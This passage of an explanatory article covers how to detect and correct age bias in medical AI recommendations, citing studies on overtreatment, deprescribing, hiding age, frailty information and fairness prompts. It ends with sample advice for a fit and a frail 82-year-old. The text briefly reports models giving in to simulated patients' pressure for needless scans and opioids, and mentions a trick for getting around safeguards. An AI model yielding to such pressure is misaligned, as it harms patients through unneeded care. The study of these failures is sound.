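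Training directly on the problem can be sensible when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a single known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. A jump in recommendations for bypass surgery at age 80 might be equally narrow. But researchers have found age gaps in advice on surgery, mentions of clinical trials and choices between patients, so training on one kind of question may not correct the answers to others.

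A developer should keep some tests out of training and make them unlike the training cases. These tests could use different diseases, spoken questions, messages from relatives, and patients who reveal their age only indirectly, such as by mentioning great-grandchildren. They should also include frail patients, because a model that had only learned to recommend more treatment to older people would do well on every case with a fit patient.

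## Can instructions and inputs correct the bias without causing overtreatment?

The most promising correction is to tell the model about the patient's frailty, daily function and goals, which are better grounds for a decision than age. Hiding the patient's age or telling the model to be fair could replace undertreatment with overtreatment. Hospitals, software companies and patients can make any of these changes without retraining the model. No published study appears to have tested these approaches on age bias in treatment advice, so the evidence comes from related problems.

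### Counting both kinds of error

A good correction should reduce both undertreatment and overtreatment. One way to check is to add up the two errors, each weighted by how bad it is:

total harm = (missed benefits × severity) + (needless treatments × severity)

The table compares four policies for the earlier example of 100 fit 80-year-olds, in which a treatment would help 70 and harm 30. One policy uses an assessment that identifies most of the 70 but is sometimes wrong. Needless treatments include those that only burden the patient.

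| Policy | Missed benefits | Needless treatments | Total harm if both errors are equally bad | Total harm if needless treatment is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Always treat | 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Treat 40 at random | 42 | 12 | 54 | 78 |
| Treat after an imperfect assessment | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Always treating does less harm than never treating unless a needless treatment is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed benefit (70 ÷ 30). The assessment does better than both under either weighting. Changing a model from never recommending treatment to always recommending it might therefore reduce total harm, but it would also create 30 cases of overtreatment.

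For a single patient, the same reasoning gives a threshold. Treatment is worthwhile if the chance that it helps is greater than

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If needless treatment and missed treatment are equally bad, the threshold for treating is a 50% chance of benefit. If needless treatment is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so a patient with a 70% chance of benefit should not have the treatment. The patient should decide how bad each error is relative to the other.

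Telling a model in the prompt how bad each kind of error is may not be enough. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on classifying 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts used three different wordings to say that one kind of error was up to 20 times as bad as the other. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly as the stated harm of each error increased. The models were fairly small and old, so newer ones may do better. A hospital could also have the model estimate the chance of benefit and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

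### Do models recommend too much care or too little?

If models already recommend too much care, pushing them to treat older patients more could do harm. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Rewriting the patient's message in a more emotional or uncertain tone, or changing the patient's gender, often made this worse. The study did not vary age, and its models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer ones have replaced.

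Pressure from users can also lead models to recommend unnecessary care. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients tried to persuade models to provide care the patients did not need. They succeeded in 44% of requests for CT scans and 27% of requests for opioids. Pressure from a worried relative might similarly lead a model to recommend an unnecessary scan for an older patient.

When models write a whole plan of care, however, most of their severe errors are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The 20 recent models and four clinical AI tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.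 Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a model isn't safe just because it recommends little.

These findings are compatible. A model that answers yes too often will recommend needless scans, and writing a long plan gives it many chances to omit something. The same model could make both errors for the same patient.

The number of omissions also depends on who scores the answers. *IatroBench* (2026) tests models on 60 scenarios chosen because safety rules and medical needs conflict. For seven of the answers, a structured scoring method gave an average omission score of 1.43, while two physicians gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. A developer could therefore report a large fall in undertreatment that doctors would hardly notice.

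### Starting and stopping medicines

Doctors already have a checklist for reviewing older people's medicines. According to the review *Deprescribing*, its latest version has 133 STOPP criteria for drugs that may be inappropriate and 57 START criteria for useful drugs that doctors may have left out.

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) used the STOPP/START checklist to test SEMPA, an AI system that recommends medicines. Compared with an older program, SEMPA triggered 58% fewer STOPP warnings and covered 34% more of the drugs that START recommends. A good correction should produce this pattern, but following the checklist more closely does not prove that patients would be healthier.

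A model used to reduce overtreatment can also recommend stopping useful drugs. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, tested GPT-4o on 92 emergency patients aged 65 and over who took at least five medicines. The model was right 83% of the time when it flagged a deprescribing criterion as relevant to one of their drugs, but only 47% of the time when it recommended stopping the drug. For example, it advised stopping the blood thinner warfarin because it mistook the drug's intended effect on clotting for a bleeding disorder.

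Many of the errors came from complicated exceptions or missing information. The researchers had already removed many criteria that would be hard to apply using records. One example is a rule about statins for people aged 85 and over that depends on whether they are frail and likely to die within three years.

### Hiding the patient's age

The simplest way to stop a model from using a patient's age is to remove it from the message, but other details can still reveal it. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a study of anonymized text, lists "retired" among the words that reveal a person's occupation and "widow" among those that reveal sex. Both words also suggest old age. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that family relationships and medical history can reveal sensitive facts even after a program has removed names and other identifiers.

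Suppose half of a chatbot's users are 60 and half are 85, and that 25% of the younger group and 95% of the older group are retired. If a message mentions retirement but not age, there is a 79% chance that the writer is 85. Suppose also that 5% of the younger group and 50% of the older group are widowed. If the message also mentions being widowed, and the two clues are independent within each age group, the chance rises to 97%.

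Test results may also reveal age. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions for working out a person's age group from results such as creatinine, a measure of kidney function. A hospital would have to remove much of the medical record to hide age completely.

Hiding age can also make the bias harder to find. If a program deletes the age before the model sees the case, a counterfactual audit that changes a patient's age from 60 to 85 will send the model the same text twice. The model will appear unbiased even if it recommends less treatment when other details, such as being retired and widowed, suggest that a patient is old.

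Successfully hiding a patient's age would cause other problems, because age affects the right dose of some drugs, the risk of disease and the time a patient has to benefit. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old man with weak kidneys who took the blood thinner apixaban. The model wrongly advised a lower dose, which he would have needed only if he had been about 80 or weighed less. Without his age, no model could reliably have given the right answer.

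Hiding age makes more sense in narrow decisions where doctors have already accounted for its medical effects. For example, if a hospital has judged two patients equally likely to benefit from home monitoring, it could leave out their ages when it asks a model to help choose between them.

### Telling the model about frailty and goals

Information about frailty can reduce both undertreatment and overtreatment without changing how many people get treatment. Of the two invented hospitals described earlier, the one that ignored frailty made about 46 probable errors for every 100 patients aged 80, and the one that assessed it made about 18. A model could make a similar improvement, but only if it uses the information well.

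Normand and colleagues found that this does not always happen. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. It detected a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but its answer was completely right for only 46.9% of the 277. One patient was a woman of 80 with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs, and the model recommended restarting all four. The clinician who reviewed the case thought stopping them had been appropriate near the end of her life.

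The model also made the opposite mistake. It advised a 41-year-old woman to stop taking propranolol, which she probably took for anxiety, because her record contained frailty codes for falls and dizziness. The reviewer found no other sign of a problem. A frailty label can mislead a model much as age can. Models are less likely to misread concrete facts about what a patient can do, and the patient can correct those facts more easily.

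These results depend on the judgment of one clinician, who saw the model's answers before judging them and so may have been too ready to agree. The records also contained no free-text notes, so the model had no information about what patients wanted. Normand and colleagues suggest giving such systems the patient's prognosis and goals, and letting them request missing information.

Stating a patient's goals does not always change a model's advice much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added patient preferences to two medical cases, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the preference every time, but their ratings of how aggressive their own advice was changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

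| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

Basu describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the study's figures give 13% to 27%. A small change can be right if only one treatment is sensible. Two cases with one run of each are too little to rank the models, but the study does show that a model can mention a patient's wishes without acting on them.

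Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values first did not help. Having it score each treatment against those values increased the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, but this was a difference of only one answer out of eight.

Models' recommendations also depend on how the case is presented. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure for 80 patients with a narrowed heart valve. The models agreed poorly with the hospital's specialists when given the original reports, but much better when given short summaries written by physicians. A few lines on the patient's function and goals at the top of a case may therefore help more than the same facts deep in a medical record.

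### Looking up guidelines

A model that searches current guidelines is less likely to rely on outdated practice. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the four clinical tools that look up medical sources made fewer severe errors than the general models. The tools may also differ from those models in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole difference.

Guidelines help less if the model cannot apply them to the patient. When Roeschl and colleagues added a summary of the European guideline to the original reports, most models barely improved. When given both the guideline and a short case summary, the best models did about as well as a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart.

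That guideline uses age 75 as one dividing line between open surgery and the catheter procedure. In one run, LLaMA-2, an older model, correctly recommended surgery for a 68-year-old man, citing that he was younger than 75. In another run, it recommended the catheter procedure for the same man, so looking up the guideline did not make its advice consistent. A model that followed the rule consistently could still recommend different treatments for 74-year-olds and 75-year-olds for no medical reason.

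Software can reduce this problem by retrieving, along with each cutoff, the reason for it and the patients it covers.

Most guidelines cover one disease at a time, so a model that follows several of them can overtreat a patient with several illnesses. In the NHS study, the model recommended another blood pressure drug for an 82-year-old woman to bring her pressure below 140/90. The reviewer thought her frailty and risk of falling might outweigh the benefit. Only 25 of the 178 failures in that study were factual errors. Searching for guidelines would not fix the others, such as acting without enough information or ignoring the patient's situation.

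### Telling a model to be fair

If a hospital added a sentence to every prompt telling the model not to discriminate, the model could start bringing in personal attributes that the question didn't mention. In August 2026, Mardian and Liu reported in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* on 47 models that had answered medical questions with and without one sentence about diversity and equity. The sentence increased the share of answers that brought in such attributes from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of similar length had far less effect.

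Most of the additions concerned race or income, though models sometimes added an age. About 91% were general statements about a population, and many were true. But in 0.71% of all answers, the model attached an invented attribute to the patient.

The additions changed the model's choice in 2.4% of answers, almost always to a wrong option. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a woman's thyroid disease, but when the equity sentence was added, it discussed disease rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose the wrong diagnosis. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so the sentence may also have corrected some answers, or some of the changed answers may already have been wrong.

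Rates of added attributes ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording. Mardian and Liu did not test instructions about ageism, but they suspect that other instructions have similar effects. If so, telling a model to "consider frailty in older patients" might lead it to assume that an 82-year-old is frail. It would be safer to tell the model to ask about frailty and never assume it.

### When patients should be treated differently

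An instruction to treat everyone alike has another problem, because some differences are justified. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests could be passed by a model that ignored differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, in half of which the groups should be treated differently. For instance, American law has required men but not women to register for military service. They used two measures:

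difference awareness = justified differences recognized ÷ questions where a difference is justified

contextual awareness = justified differences recognized ÷ (justified differences recognized + differences made where none is justified)

These measures could be applied to age with a test of 100 questions where age should change the advice, such as cancer screening at 60 and at 90, and 100 where it should not. A good model would need high scores on both measures. A model that ignores age would score zero on difference awareness, while one that always recommends less care for the older patient would score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

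Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Two that did almost perfectly on earlier fairness tests seldom scored above 75% on the study's new measures. In nearly every test, telling models to be unbiased made them worse at recognizing justified differences between groups. Prompts that encouraged them to notice differences led them to make more unjustified distinctions. The questions did not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the size of the effect on age bias in medical recommendations is unknown.

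Splitting the decision into two steps may work better. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models first decide whether a group difference mattered and then answer the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But when the researchers corrected a model's first step, its final answer did not always improve.

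For age, the first step would be to ask the model whether it still matters given the patient's function, illnesses and likely lifespan. This is more specific than asking for step-by-step reasoning, which did not eliminate age gaps in *MedVoiceBias*, but it still needs testing on both fit and frail patients.

### Advice for two women of 82

The 82-year-old woman from the beginning has told the chatbot only her age and diagnosis. Unless her symptoms were urgent, a good assistant would ask a few questions before choosing between treatment and comfort care. The table shows her answers and those of a frail woman of the same age with the same cancer.

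| Question | Fit woman | Frail woman |
|---|---|---|
| How far has the cancer spread, and what have your doctors offered? | It has not spread; she has not seen a specialist | It has not spread; a doctor mentioned full-dose chemotherapy |
| What can you do without help? | Walks to the shops and runs her home | Needs help with washing and has fallen twice this year |
| What other illnesses and medicines do you have? | One pill for blood pressure | Heart failure and nine medicines |
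| Have you lost weight or had trouble with your memory? | No | She has lost weight |
| Who can help you at home? | A neighbor and a daughter nearby | A daughter who lives with her |
| What matters most to you? | More years, if she can stay independent | Staying at home and having less pain |

The assistant could give the fit woman this advice:

"Your age alone is no reason to rule out treatment. You are active and have few other health problems, so doctors may be able to offer you the same treatment as a younger person. I recommend seeing a cancer specialist soon and asking for a geriatric assessment before you decide. You can ask how much time treatment is likely to add, how it could affect your independence and whether a gentler option would work nearly as well. You can also get help with symptoms during treatment."

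The frail woman needs different advice:

"Full-dose chemotherapy could easily do you more harm than good, and it could keep you away from home. Before you decide, I suggest asking for a geriatric assessment and finding out whether the cancer is causing your weakness. If it is, a gentler treatment might make you stronger. I also suggest asking for palliative care now to help with your pain, whatever you decide about the cancer. You could also ask for help with eating and preventing falls, and for a review of your medicines. It's best not to stop any medicine on your own, because some are dangerous to stop suddenly."

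*Polypharmacy in Older Adults* describes how a doctor could do that review. The doctor lists every medicine and the reason for it, looks for harmful or missing drugs, and decides which to stop first. They then adapt the plan to the patient's goals and watch for problems after each change.

If the fit woman were 62, the advice about chemotherapy should be nearly the same, though she would have more time to benefit from treatments that work slowly. If she had said she wanted above all to avoid the hospital, the assistant should explain what she might gain from treatment and then help her plan for comfort care. If the frail woman said she would accept severe side effects for a chance to see a grandchild's wedding, the assistant should suggest discussing a reduced dose with her specialist and be honest about the risk.

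When people do not answer the questions, the assistant can explain that treatment is often worth considering for an 82-year-old who is active and otherwise well, that a gentler approach is often better for someone who needs daily help, and that a doctor can find out which description fits.
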